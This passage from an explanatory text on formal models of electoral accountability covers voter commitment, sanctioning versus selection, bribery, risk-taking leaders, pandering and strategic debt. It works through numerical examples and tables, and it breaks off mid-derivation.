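Indifference protects the voter's threat against one kind of failure. An incumbent who misses the standard would like her to forgive him, but she gains nothing by doing so because she is equally well off with either candidate. Schwabe (2010), in *Essays on the Quality of Government*, relates this to a test from game theory called weak renegotiation-proofness. An equilibrium fails the test if, at some point, all the players would strictly prefer to switch to another way of continuing that the equilibrium itself contains.

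But if the voter loses even 0.01 by replacing an incumbent, she strictly prefers to keep him after a bad term. Some such loss seems likely, because new governments need time to learn the job. If she has no other reason to dismiss him, he can do nothing and stay in office, and her total falls from 2.78 to zero. A loss of 0.01 would hardly matter to her if she could commit.

The cost of replacing an incumbent is central to Levine and colleagues' model of bribery, in which some politicians are honest. Voters learn whether an incumbent is corrupt, and they sometimes catch him taking a bribe. Without commitment, they weigh the cost of replacing a corrupt incumbent against the chance of getting an honest successor. Their decision is the same whether or not they caught him, so he takes every bribe. If voters could commit, at moderate replacement costs they would dismiss corrupt incumbents only if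 they caught them taking a bribe, and corrupt politicians would turn down small bribes to stay in office for larger ones.

Small random preferences also undermine the promise. Suppose that on election day the voter slightly likes or dislikes the incumbent for reasons unrelated to his work. She is then almost never exactly indifferent, so she votes on that feeling. His work no longer affects his chance of re-election, so he stops working.

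Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, study games in which players move in turn and all but at most one of them have a limited view of the past. They prove that only Markov equilibria survive when small, independent random changes affect everyone's payoffs. Ferejohn's game doesn't fit their assumptions exactly, because effort is hidden, but their result casts doubt on rules like his re-election standard. Past performance no longer affects anyone's future payoff, so the voter would ignore it in a Markov equilibrium.

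A model with a single voter leaves out competition between voters, which can also weaken their control over the incumbent. Ferejohn considers an electorate in which each person cares only about her own share of what the government produces. Suppose three voters each demand 10 in return for their vote. The incumbent needs only two votes, so he gives the third voter nothing. She would do better to ask for 9 and replace one of the other two, who would then ask for 8. The bidding continues until everyone demands nothing and the incumbent does nothing.

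Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to agree to judge the incumbent by total output instead of their own shares, which restores the control that a single voter would have. They can keep this agreement because, when candidates are identical, it never requires anyone to vote against her own interests. Ferejohn leaves open how voters would reach it. They may disagree about which measure to use, and the incumbent will try to win some of them over with private benefits.

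Indifference can also help the voter, because a slight wish to reward good conduct can settle a tie, just as a slight cost of change can. *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability* (Blumenthal and Nunnari, 2024) models voters who like to reward fair actions and punish unfair ones, as well as to choose able politicians. If the voter in Ferejohn's model got satisfaction worth 0.02 from dismissing an incumbent who missed the standard, this would outweigh a replacement cost of 0.01 and make her threat credible again. The voter in the accounts example would need a much stronger motive to keep her word to a bad incumbent. The promise is therefore most credible when candidates are so similar that a modest sense of fairness can outweigh the differences between them.

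## What changes when politicians differ: sanctioning against selection

Ferejohn's voter can keep her promises because she doesn't care who wins. When politicians differ in ability or honesty, she does care. She can then use her vote to reward or punish the incumbent for what he has done (sanctioning) or to choose the candidate she expects to do better in future (selection).

Fearon argued in his 1999 chapter on accountability that a voter who looks ahead will care only about selection. By election day the incumbent's effort is in the past, and the voter can affect only who governs next. Snyder and Ting (2008), in *Interest Groups and the Electoral Control of Politicians*, quote his conclusion that the electorate would like to commit to a rule that motivates self-interested politicians, but when the time comes to vote it makes sense to "focus completely on the question of type". They say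 the argument applies when politicians have policy preferences of their own and either the game or each politician's career comes to an end.

### How a few good politicians can halve the voter's payoff

The damage doesn't shrink as good politicians become rarer. Suppose, for example, that a game has two terms and the incumbent values winning the second at 2.5. In the first term he chooses an effort *a*, which lowers his payoff by *a*²/2. The voter sees only a result, which is his effort plus luck. Luck is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She re-elects him if the result is at least *k*.

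A little more effort raises his chance of re-election in proportion to the height of the bell curve at *k* − *a*. If φ stands for that height, he works until

*a* = 2.5 × φ(*k* − *a*).

The curve is highest in the middle, at 0.399. If all politicians are alike, the voter can set *k* equal to the effort she expects, and she gets 2.5 × 0.399, or about 1. No politician works in the second term, because no election follows it.

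Now let one politician in a hundred be good, which here means that he supplies an effort of 3 in every term, election or no election. The voter wants to keep an incumbent who is more likely to be good than a newcomer is. A result is evidence in his favour if it lies closer to 3 than to *a*, so she re-elects him when it reaches (3 + *a*)/2. An ordinary politician then works until

*a* = 2.5 × φ((3 − *a*)/2),

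which gives an effort of only 0.44. The share of good politicians doesn't appear in this equation. Effort drops from 1.00 to 0.44 whether they make up one in a hundred or one in a million, and returns to 1.00 only when there are none at all.

| Politicians and voter | First-term result | Second-term result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% good, voter commits to the old standard | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
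| 1% good, voter cannot commit | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Selecting as well as she can gains the voter about 0.01 in the second term but loses her 0.55 in the first, so she would be better off if there were no good politicians than if there were a few.

The voter's standard of 1.72 still gives ordinary politicians some reason to work, but it is too high to motivate them much. Only one in ten of them reaches it, and a little extra effort hardly changes the odds. If good politicians supplied 1 instead of 3, the standard that selects best would also be about 1, and ordinary politicians would work almost as hard as before. If good politicians supplied 4, ordinary politicians' effort would fall to 0.16.

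The economist Timothy Besley drew a similar lesson in a 2006 book that Snyder and Ting also quote, calling the model with identical politicians "rather fragile".

### When good results are evidence of a good politician

Selection can also create incentives. In Banks and Sundaram's *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, a long-lived principal employs a series of agents who differ in type, and she can't commit to a rule for keeping them. In some equilibria, she keeps an agent only if his results pass a cut-off, and better agents take better actions. Good results are then evidence of a good agent, so it is in her own interest to keep an agent who produces them. An agent who wants to stay therefore has to produce good results, even though she isn't trying to motivate him.

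Differences between politicians can even help to prevent the unravelling in Barro's model, where voters refuse to re-elect anyone to a final term. If politicians differ, the voter may keep an incumbent she expects to slack, because he is probably able. A working-paper version of *Optimal Retention in Principal/Agent Models* (Banks and Sundaram, 1998) shows that agents of each type are more productive than they would be if theirs were the only type. The paper also shows a later drawback for the principal, which is that the productivity of an agent she keeps necessarily declines.

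Yet Banks and Sundaram find that uncertainty about types can't benefit the principal, here the voter, except in cases they call uninteresting. With a limit of two terms, keeping an incumbent only postpones the arrival of a newcomer by one term, so the voter will keep him only if she expects his last term to be at least as good as her long-run average. No last term can be better than what the best type does with no election ahead of him, so her average can't exceed that in any equilibrium, however keen newcomers are to win a second term. A voter who could commit wouldn't face this ceiling, because she could reward a hard-working newcomer with a last term that she expected to be worse than average.

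### Politicians who badly want to stay

In the example where one politician in a hundred is good, only ordinary politicians responded to the election. In Duggan and Martinelli's *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy* (2019), every type can respond. Their model has two terms, neither the politicians nor the voter can commit, and the voter sees only a noisy outcome of the policy. They find that politicians who care enough about office still choose high policies.

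A simplified version has two equally common types of politician, whose favourite policies are 0 and 1. A politician loses utility equal to half the square of the distance between his policy and his favourite. The voter prefers higher policies, and luck follows the same bell curve as before. She knows that the winner will choose his own favourite in the second term, so she wants the type whose favourite is 1. She therefore sets her standard halfway between the policies she expects from the two types in the first term.

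If both types raise their policies by the same amount, each ends up half a unit from the standard and has the same incentive to go further. If office is worth β, both add β × φ(½), or 0.352β. At β = 2 they choose 0.70 and 1.70, and at β = 4 they choose 1.41 and 2.41. The voter gets these higher policies even though she votes only to select.

In the accounts example, by contrast, a more valuable second term did not help the voter, because a bad incumbent revealed that he was bad by doing the good act. Here a weak politician who chooses a high policy looks like an able one. Whether selection undermines the incentive therefore depends on whether a bad politician reveals or hides his type when he does what the voter wants.

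Concealment eventually stops being worthwhile for the low type. At β = 5 he would have to choose 1.76 to stay concealed, and his payoff would be about −0.01, including his chance of re-election. He would get 0.08 by choosing 0.28 and relying on luck to be re-elected. Duggan and Martinelli call the alternatives "going for broke" and "taking it easy", and show that one marginal type may choose between them at random.

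As office becomes more valuable, the voter's standard rises without limit. Politicians who are better than the average challenger choose ever higher policies, but some weaker types may stay close to the policies they prefer. Under further conditions on politicians' preferences, even the lowest type almost always chooses a policy high enough to meet the standard, and nearly every incumbent wins re-election. The voter then gets very high policies in the first term but no longer learns much about the incumbent she re-elects.

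High policies are good for the voter only if more is always better. Duggan and Martinelli cite economic stimulus and aggressive trade policy, both of which can go too far. Suppose the voter's favourite policy is 1, and her loss is the square of the distance from it. Without an election, the two types choose 0 and 1, and her average loss in the first term is 0.5. At β = 2 her loss falls to 0.29, but at β = 4 it rises to 1.07, because the high type now chooses 2.41. She would prefer that he stop at 1, but if she rewarded moderation, she would re-elect more of the politicians whose favourite is 0. The leaders who kept too much disputed land had the same reason to overdo a policy that able leaders favour.

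These results need higher outcomes to be evidence of higher policies, and extreme outcomes to be almost conclusive. Politicians' favourite policies must also follow the same order as the voter's ranking of types. Without this order, she couldn't tell from a high outcome whom to keep.

### When hard work hides ability

The models so far assume that politicians know their own types. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg 2017) assumes that an incumbent doesn't know how able he is, so his choice of effort can't reveal his ability. His effort still affects what voters learn, because it changes how much the results of able and less able politicians differ.

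Effort and ability are complements if extra effort improves an able politician's results more than a weak one's, and substitutes if it improves the weak one's more. Ashworth and colleagues prove that more effort makes results more informative about ability when the two are complements, and less informative when they are substitutes.

Suppose the result is effort multiplied by ability, plus luck, and ability is either 1 or 2. The expected results of the two types then differ by 1 if effort is 1, and by 3 if effort is 3. If luck follows a standard normal distribution, a voter who initially thinks the two types equally likely re-elects an able incumbent 69 per cent of the time when effort is 1 and 93 per cent when it is 3. More effort gives her both better results and better selection, so sanctioning and selection don't conflict here.

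The authors' example of substitutes is a politician who must monitor the bureaucracy. An incumbent who has good relations with it gets good service whether or not he monitors it, while one with bad relations gets good service only by monitoring it closely. In the figures below, the able politician's result is very nearly 10 at any level of effort. Neither type makes an effort in the second term.

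| First-term effort | Able politician's result | Weak politician's result | First-term average | Second-term average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.50 | 12.50 |
| Moderate | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 5.96 | 15.46 |
| High | 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 5.20 | 15.10 |

The voter is clearly better off with some effort than with none. But when weak politicians move from moderate to high effort, she gains 0.4 in the first term and loses about 0.76 in the second, because she can then hardly tell the types apart. A reform that raised the value of office would make incumbents work harder and could leave her worse off.

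Even within one job, effort and ability can be complements at some levels of effort and not at others. Ashworth and colleagues suggest that an expert legislator's first hours on a bill may achieve more than a novice's, but that later the expert is adding finishing touches while the novice is still improving the substance. Sanctioning and selection may then conflict only when incumbents already work hard.

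Under some conditions, two societies with identical rules can also settle into different equilibria, one with more effort than the other. This happens because the voter sets her standard according to the effort she expects, and the incumbent chooses his effort according to her standard. A strict standard does not prove that incumbents are working hard. Voters who expect more effort may set a more lenient standard, because effort also changes what they can learn from the results.

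### Waiting for a politician who needs no incentive

If selection works well enough, voters may no longer need to motivate politicians. Kartik and colleagues study this over an unlimited number of terms, where each voter cares only about the coming term. Good politicians always work, while opportunists work only if it benefits them. Voters judge both by noisy results.

When politicians are patient and find effort easy, and results closely reflect that effort, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists work in every term. But in other equilibria, opportunists keep returning to office and slacking. Voters in those equilibria sometimes dismiss an incumbent who is more likely than a newcomer to be good, because they expect that if he is an opportunist, he will slack more than a new opportunist would.

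When conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working in every term, the long-run result is better, because every equilibrium eventually reaches a good politician whom voters keep forever. Opportunists slack often enough that their results reveal their type, and voters replace them even if they expect little from the next newcomer. Eventually a good politician builds a reputation strong enough to survive bad luck.

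This is the most optimistic reply to Fearon, since voters need no commitment and eventually get permanent effort. But it guarantees nothing about earlier terms, and it relies on good politicians staying good. If they can become corrupt in office, as in the next model, voters can't settle on one of them permanently.

### Voters who know that the incumbent is corrupt

In some replies to Fearon, selection motivates politicians, but only if voters are still unsure about the incumbent when they vote. In the bribery model of Levine and colleagues, voters learn before the election whether the incumbent is corrupt, so good conduct can't improve his reputation.

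Each term, a corrupt politician gets one chance to take a bribe, whose size only he knows. In the paper's numerical example, the size is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the bribe costs the voter as much as the politician gains. A new politician is honest with probability 0.2, an honest one stays honest for another term with probability 0.8, and the next term counts 0.95 times as much as this one. Replacing an incumbent costs the voter *c*. Bribes sometimes come to light before the election, and here we assume this happens a quarter of the time.

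Without commitment, the voter ignores whether she caught the corrupt incumbent, and he takes every bribe. With these numbers, she replaces every corrupt incumbent if *c* is below 19/48 (about 0.40) and keeps them all if it is higher.

If the voter commits to dismissing a corrupt incumbent when she catches him taking a bribe, and to keeping him otherwise, staying in office is worth about 2.11 to him. Taking a bribe gives him a one-in-four chance of losing office, so he refuses any bribe smaller than 2.11/4, or about 0.53. The average amount he takes per term falls from 0.50 to 0.36, and the voter catches him in about 12 per cent of terms.

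Under this policy, the voter promises to keep a corrupt incumbent she hasn't caught and threatens to dismiss one she has. The table gives her average loss per term from bribes and replacements when the first incumbent is corrupt, with later terms given less weight.

| Cost of replacement | What she does without commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss if she dismisses only those she catches | What she would like to go back on |
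|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Replaces every corrupt incumbent | 0.39 | 0.35 | The promise to keep those she hasn't caught |
| 1 | Keeps every corrupt incumbent | 0.50 | 0.44 | The threat to dismiss those she has caught |

At a replacement cost of 0.2, the chance of an honest successor is worth 0.28 to the voter, so she would like to get rid of a corrupt incumbent even if he has done what she asked. At a cost of 1, a new politician is worth only 0.35 to her, so she would like to forgive an incumbent whom she has just caught. Below a cost of about 0.29 she can want to break her promise to re-elect him, and above it her threat to remove him. The incumbent has to believe both, because he won't refuse a bribe to save a job that he will lose anyway or keep whatever he does.

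Even a voter who can commit won't use this policy if *c*, the loss from replacing an incumbent, is very small or very large. With these numbers, she does best to replace every corrupt incumbent if *c* is below 0.11 and to keep them all if it is above 1.58.

Levine and colleagues point out that a constitution can carry out part of the threat by barring convicted politicians from office. It is harder to see what would make voters re-elect a politician who has not been caught but whom they know to be corrupt. They give the example of Huey Long, an American politician whom voters kept re-electing although many people believed he was corrupt and nobody proved the charges. But voters may have kept him for other reasons, such as liking his policies or expecting his rivals to be no better.

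### Why better monitoring can hurt

If more bribes come to light, corrupt politicians become more careful, but the voter also has to dismiss them more often. Levine and colleagues show that she can lose more from the extra dismissals than she gains from the extra care. In their example, the replacement cost is 1.5, more than the largest possible bribe. Keeping every corrupt incumbent gives her a loss of 0.5, and the table shows what happens if she dismisses those she catches.

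| Bribes that come to light | Smallest bribe a corrupt politician takes | Terms in which she catches him | Voter's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 6% | 0.4996 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 12% | 0.4914 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 16% | 0.4952 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 18% | 0.5004 |

The voter's loss is lowest when about a quarter of bribes come to light, though the differences are small. When half come to light, she does slightly better by giving up and re-electing every incumbent. By the paper's formulas, politicians then take a bribe in 100 per cent of terms in the long run, up from 34 per cent at a detection rate of 40 per cent.

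She can avoid this if she can also commit to a lottery. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, forgiving half of those she catches, chosen at random, restores the outcome she had at 25 per cent. The better auditors then neither harm nor help her.

In this model, better detection of bribes makes no difference to a voter who can't commit, because she ignores bribes when she votes. Knowing the incumbent's type hurts her. If she didn't know it, catching him would prove him corrupt, and a clean record would count in his favour. If the burden of replacing him was neither too small nor too large, it could then be in her interest to dismiss him if he was caught and keep him if he wasn't. Her wish to select honest politicians would give corrupt newcomers a reason to refuse bribes.

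More precise results can also leave the voter worse off. In the example with one good politician in a hundred, reducing the standard deviation of luck from 1 to 0.5 would help a voter who could commit. Effort would affect the odds of re-election more strongly, so she could raise ordinary politicians' effort from 1.00 to about 1.82. Without commitment, their average effort would fall from 0.44 to 0.04. Results would separate them so clearly from good politicians that about 60 in every 61 would hardly try, while the remaining one would try very hard. The voter would pick good politicians more reliably, but her total over the two terms would fall from 0.52 to 0.13.

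Better information can help even a voter who can't commit. Ashworth and colleagues find that when effort and type are complements, greater effort also gives voters better information, and they gain from both. Information can hurt voters when it reveals the incumbent's type regardless of how hard he tries. Levine and colleagues cite Bengt Holmström's related point that better information about an agent's type weakens his incentive to prove himself through hard work.

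### When every politician performs like the worst one

Snyder and Ting solve the same model with and without voter commitment, so they can measure what the voter loses without it. Their politicians have no policy preferences and differ only in how much they value office. An interest group tries to buy policy from the incumbent, and it has to pay more if he values office more. The voter learns how much the incumbent values office once he takes office.

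Suppose the voter's favourite policy is 0 and the group's is 3, and the group's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from 3. If each term counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, holding office for ever is worth ten times its value per term. Suppose this total is 1 for a low type and 4 for a high type.

If the voter promises a low type permanent re-election for choosing 2, the group would gain 1 by moving him to 3 but would have to pay him 1 to make up for losing office, so it leaves him alone. By the same calculation, the voter can hold a high type to a policy of 1. If she can commit, she can make both promises, though Snyder and Ting show that she may prefer to remove the lowest types and wait for a politician who is more expensive for the group to buy.

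Without commitment, the voter can't ask more of the high type than of the low type. If the high type chose 1 and the low type chose 2, the high type would be better than an average newcomer. She would want to keep him whatever he did, so the group could get a policy of 3 from him for a trivial bribe. She would want to replace the low type whatever he did, so the group could bribe him just as cheaply.

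The voter can reward conduct only if both types are worth the same to her. She can't do this by holding the low type to 1, because the group would gain 4 by moving him and he costs only 1. So she has to let the high type choose 2 as well. Snyder and Ting prove this for any range of types: in the voter's best stationary equilibrium, every politician performs like the one who values office least. Even if the others valued office more, she would be no better off as long as any of the lowest type remained in the pool.

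In a stationary equilibrium, politicians and groups don't react to the voter's broken promises. Snyder and Ting also consider the case where they do. If the voter breaks her word, policy moves to the group's preferred policy for a number of terms, and she re-elects nobody during that time. If this punishment lasts long enough, she keeps her promises and does as well as she could if she were able to commit to them.

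## What incumbents do when they doubt the promise

In the accounts example, a bad incumbent can't save himself by keeping the books shut, because good incumbents open theirs. He would be safer with a choice that good incumbents also make. *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions* (Aghion and Jackson, 2014) studies a leader who always has such a choice, because he can decline to act. The paper begins with George McClellan, a Union general in the American Civil War. Abraham Lincoln sarcastically offered to borrow McClellan's army if the general had no use for it. Lincoln objected to McClellan's repeated failure to attack when he had the chance, much more than to how hard he worked.

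### A safe choice and a risky one

In each term of Aghion and Jackson's model, there is an even chance that a good opportunity exists. If the leader acts, the voter gains 1 when the opportunity is real and loses *v*, which is more than 1, when it isn't. If he does nothing, she gets 0 and never finds out what would have happened.

The leader receives a private signal about the opportunity before he chooses. A competent leader's signal is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half, while an incompetent leader's signal is no better than a coin toss. Neither the leader nor the voter knows whether he is competent, and both initially put the probability at λ₀. After each term the voter can keep him or give up *c* to replace him with a newcomer, who is also competent with probability λ₀. The leader wants only to stay in office, although the results also hold if he values success, as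 long as he cares enough about office.

Suppose half of all leaders are competent and always receive correct signals, and each term counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Let *v* be 1.4 and *c* be 0.03. A competent leader who follows his signals acts only on real opportunities, so he gives the voter 0.5 per term on average. An incompetent one acts half the time and is wrong in half of those cases, so he gives the voter −0.1. A newcomer is therefore worth 0.2 per term. A leader who fails once must be incompetent, and from then on he serves the voter best by doing nothing.

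### Tenure and random dismissal

The voter wants the leader to act on a favourable signal, but a newcomer who does so has a one in four chance of failing. If the voter can commit, she can promise to keep him in office even if he fails. She can also make inaction risky by sometimes dismissing leaders who choose it.

If only two terms remain and the voter dismisses every leader who fails, she must also dismiss a random quarter of those who play safe, or no leader will act. Favourable and unfavourable signals are equally common, so for every leader she dismisses for failing, she dismisses another who was probably right to wait. The policy is then worthwhile only if replacing a failed leader gains her more than 2*c*, the loss from two replacements. In the example, she gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and loses 0.06.

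The table compares some arrangements when there is no last term. The averages follow from the model's assumptions and include the cost of bringing in the first leader. They assume that a leader with nothing to lose acts in the voter's interest.

| Arrangement | Voter's average payoff per term | What she would later want to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every leader who fails, and a few who play safe | 0.350 | Keep those who played safe |
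| Give tenure after the first success | 0.291 | Dismiss a tenured leader who fails |
| Give every newcomer tenure | 0.232 | Dismiss a leader who fails |
| Replace every leader after one term | 0.170 | Keep a leader who succeeded |
| Choose freely at every election | 0 at most | Nothing |

The threat of dismissal for playing safe can be small, because a leader who expects a long career has a lot to lose. In the top row, when a newcomer plays safe for a term, the voter dismisses him about 8 per cent of the time, and less often once he has had some successes. In the second row, when a leader who has yet to act plays safe for a term, she dismisses him about 3 per cent of the time.

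The best scheme depends on the cost of replacing the incumbent. Of the top three, random dismissal does best up to a cost of about 1.5, tenure after the first success from there to about 2.1, and immediate tenure above that. Aghion and Jackson prove that the same order can occur in a version with three terms.

They also show that a sufficiently patient voter can do almost as well as if she always had a competent leader. She sets a long probation in which the leader must make a fixed number of attempts and succeed in a certain share of them. If he passes, she keeps him for ever. The number of attempts has to be fixed because a leader who had failed too often would otherwise keep gambling to try to improve his average.

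Economists had already explained tenure as a form of commitment, but for other reasons. In the research that Aghion and Jackson review, an employer who has to pay more for a valuable worker may understate his value. An "up-or-out" contract requires her to promote him or let him go, which protects his incentive to work hard because she can't keep him at low pay by pretending that he is a poor worker. The economist Lorne Carmichael suggested that academic tenure exists because professors with secure jobs have no reason to turn away talented candidates who might replace them. In Aghion and Jackson's model, tenure instead makes it safe for a leader to take risks that might expose him as incompetent.

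### Why leaders do nothing without commitment

If the voter instead chooses afresh at every election, based only on how likely the leader is to be competent, a leader can stay in office for ever by doing nothing in every term. A leader who has done nothing is just as likely to be competent as a newcomer, so replacing him would lower the voter's payoff by 0.03 without improving her chance of having a competent leader.

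A leader will take a risk only if his job is equally safe when he fails. But a failed leader is worth nothing to the voter, so she keeps him only if a newcomer's value over all future terms is no more than the replacement cost of 0.03. If it were higher, she would dismiss him, so leaders would refuse to take risks and a newcomer would be worth nothing. In any Markov equilibrium, a new leader is therefore worth at most 0.03 in total. If the voter had to replace every leader after one term, a new leader would be worth 1.73, because leaders who were certain to go would have no reason to play safe.

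Immediate tenure would solve the problem and raise the voter's average from at most 0 to 0.232. She would lose little by giving up the power to dismiss leaders, since they reveal so little without commitment. Giving up this power matters only when tenure is compared with better commitments, such as random dismissals, which would give her 0.350.

Even a leader who is almost certainly competent can't be sure of staying in office. Aghion and Jackson find that this holds in equilibria that depend on more of the past, as long as a newcomer always has some positive value to the voter. If the leader were sure of staying, he would stop acting once he came to doubt his ability, and the voter would then want to replace him. She can credibly promise to keep him if future leaders would respond to a broken promise by never acting again, but they would have to know and care how she treated their predecessors.

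This is much bleaker than Kartik and colleagues' finding on effort, where opportunists eventually reveal themselves by slacking. A leader who plays safe produces no results that voters could learn from.

### Limiting the number of terms

Aghion and Jackson's remedy is a term limit. The voter must commit to a final date but remains free to replace the leader before then. The remedy works if she would keep him until the limit even if he failed every time, because he can then act without fear of being replaced.

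This requires a failure to be fairly weak evidence about the leader. Suppose that a competent leader's signals are right only 70 per cent of the time, and that *v* is 1.1 and *c* is 0.06. A newcomer is then worth 0.080 per term, and a leader who has failed once is worth 0.054. With a one-term limit, the voter averages 0.020 per term after subtracting *c* for each replacement. A two-term limit raises this average to 0.048. The voter keeps a leader who failed in his first term because his second is worth slightly more than that average.

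A three-term limit would raise the average to 0.058 if leaders still followed their signals. But a leader who had failed twice would be worth only 0.031 in his last term, so the voter would want to replace him, and he would become cautious to avoid being replaced. Aghion and Jackson prove that the best limit is at least as long as the longest one under which no leader fears early dismissal. It may be longer, but behaviour under longer limits is harder to work out. Under a limit that removes all fear of dismissal, every leader serves the same number of terms whatever his results, so voters can't keep better leaders for longer than worse ones.

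*On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk* (Dutta and Yanni, 2017) shows that a two-term limit need not be worse than a one-term limit when the replacement cost is low enough that the voter would dismiss a leader who failed. In the paper's model, competent leaders always receive the right signal, as in the example with a replacement cost of 0.03.

Under a two-term limit, a leader who has played safe is as likely to be competent as a newcomer, but has one term left instead of two. If a newcomer acts in his first term, the voter can replace him if he fails, or keep him if he succeeds, knowing that he is more likely to be competent. This makes a newcomer more valuable than an equally promising incumbent, and possibly worth the cost of replacement.

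In the example, these advantages exactly offset the cost if newcomers act on 98 per cent of favourable signals. The voter then doesn't mind whether she keeps or replaces leaders who have played safe, so she can keep three quarters of them and replace the rest without breaking her word. Acting carries the same one in four risk of dismissal, so the leader is willing to act. The voter averages 0.200, compared with 0.170 under a one-term limit. Being able to commit to a rule for re-election to the second term as well would raise her average only to 0.203.

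The voter's indifference is less fragile here than in Ferejohn's model. If the cost of replacement rises slightly, newcomers act slightly more often, which makes them worth the extra cost. This adjustment stops at a cost of about 0.034, when newcomers already act on every favourable signal. But the same limit also allows an equilibrium in which every first-term leader plays safe and wins a second term, and the voter averages only 0.079. We can't predict from the model which equilibrium to expect.

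The voter can do better still if leaders know whether they are competent. Competent leaders then follow their signals, and incompetent ones, who would look suspicious if they never acted, gamble about 38 per cent of the time. The voter re-elects half of the leaders who play safe, and her average payoff is 0.224. Dutta and Yanni show that leaders' private knowledge helps her when the possible gain and loss are close enough in size. The extra gambles do her some harm, but they also expose incompetent leaders.

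### Refusing to admit a mistake

A leader may stick with a policy to avoid revealing that it was a mistake. Dur (1999), in *Why Do Policy Makers Stick to Inefficient Decisions?*, argues that if voters don't fully know how well a policy works, repealing it makes the leader who introduced it look incompetent, so a leader who cares enough about re-election never repeals his own policies.

Suppose that half of leaders are competent. Their policies work 80 per cent of the time, and other leaders' work 40 per cent of the time. The leader learns whether his policy works, but before the election voters see only whether he has repealed it. If leaders repealed every failed policy, a leader who repealed would have a one in four chance of being competent, and one who kept his policy would have a two in three chance. Voters would replace a leader who repealed with a newcomer, who has a one in two chance,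 so leaders keep failed policies. When every leader does this, voters learn nothing and have no reason to replace anyone.

The voter could end this by promising to re-elect leaders who admit failure. A leader who would rather drop a bad policy could then do so without losing office. The promise wouldn't make selection any worse, since she re-elects every leader with or without it, and half of them are competent. But once a leader has repealed his policy, a newcomer is twice as likely as he is to be competent, so the voter will want to break her promise.

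Majumdar and Mukand (2004), in *Policy Gambles*, find that governments may persist with a policy even when the public can see evidence that it has failed, and that this tends to happen late in the term. Early in the term, a government worried about its reputation may be too cautious, or it may try something that both it and the voters know is unlikely to work. Guaranteed re-election would remove the electoral reason for these mistakes, but voters would lose the chance to replace a government whose experiments had shown it to be incompetent.

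A guarantee could reduce effort as well. In *Policy Reputation and Political Accountability* (Kundu 2016), politicians work hard because they want their policies to look effective. The same concern makes them persist with bad policies, even when changing course is very easy. If voters promised to re-elect them whatever happened, politicians would lose this reason to persist and to work hard. A narrower promise, to forgive a leader who repeals a failed policy, might preserve more effort, but voters would still be tempted to break it.

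Leaders can also be stubborn because they overrate their own judgement. Bhaskar and Thomas, in *The Culture of Overconfidence* (2018), find that overconfidence makes this kind of inefficiency worse, and that the mere suspicion of it has a similar effect. A promise of re-election would remove the leader's worry about his reputation but wouldn't correct his opinion of the policy.

### Doing what voters already believe is right

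An incumbent can also protect himself by choosing a popular policy that he knows is wrong. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), call this pandering. In their model, an official knows which of two actions is better for voters. Voters know only which one is more likely to be better. Some officials share the voters' interests, and the rest want the opposite. In the basic version, voters don't find out before the election whether the official chose correctly.

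Suppose that the popular action is right 60 per cent of the time, that 70 per cent of officials share the voters' interests, and that voters gain 1 from each correct decision. If officials did what they wanted, the probability that an official shared the voters' interests would fall from 70 to 61 per cent after an unpopular choice and rise to 78 per cent after a popular one. Voters would therefore dismiss anyone who chose the unpopular action, even though they know it is right 40 per cent of the time.

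To get re-elected, an official who values a second term more than getting his way now always chooses the popular action in his first term, which is right 60 per cent of the time. In his second term he does what he wants, which is right 70 per cent of the time, so voters can expect 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 right decisions in total. An official who is certain to stay, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, does what he wants in both terms, so voters can expect 1.4. Since every politician panders in the first term, voters can't learn from his actions what he is like, so guaranteeing him a second term doesn't make them any worse at selecting officials.

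Voters could do slightly better with a partial promise. If a second term is worth twice as much to the official as getting his way once, they could re-elect everyone who makes the popular choice and half of those who make the unpopular one. This is just enough to stop the pandering, and it raises the total to 1.42. Maskin and Tirole's version, in which voters re-elect half of those who make the popular choice and nobody else, does equally well. Voters would have to commit to either rule, because they would rather keep everyone who made the popular choice and replace everyone else. If officials didn't pander while voters chose freely, the total would be 1.44. The judge's guaranteed second term yields 0.04 less because voters can't choose whom to keep.

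Officials may pander even when they all have the same aims. The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts study leaders who differ in how well informed they are. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) explains that an unpopular choice carries a heavier burden of proof. If voters probably won't learn in time whether the leader was right, he may do best to choose the popular policy even when it is unlikely to work. A promise to re-elect him would remove this incentive to pander, but voters would then have to keep him even if his choice showed poor judgement.

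Quick feedback can make such a promise unnecessary. Maskin and Tirole find that if voters are likely enough to learn the truth before the election, even officials who badly want to stay in office make the right choice. Officials are also less likely to pander when a decision is so important that they care more about their legacy than about another term. But a politician who plans to follow public opinion has little reason to pay for expert advice on technical questions, so a judge may be both better informed and freer to act on that information.

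Maskin and Tirole cite some evidence from American courts. Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election, and attributed this to the judges' incentives rather than to differences in who becomes a judge. Their finding suggests that elections affect how judges decide cases, but it doesn't show that elected judges rule against their better judgement.

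### Tying the successor's hands

A government that expects to lose office can try to control what happens afterwards. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that want to spend public money on different things. The party in office can't choose its successor's spending, but it can leave a debt that its successor has to repay.

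A simplified version has two terms, revenue of 1 in each, and no interest. Each party's payoff in a term is the square root of what the government spends on its favourite purpose, and it gets nothing from the other party's spending. If the party in office borrows *b* and expects to be re-elected with probability *P*, it chooses *b* to maximize

√(1 + *b*) + *P*√(1 − *b*).

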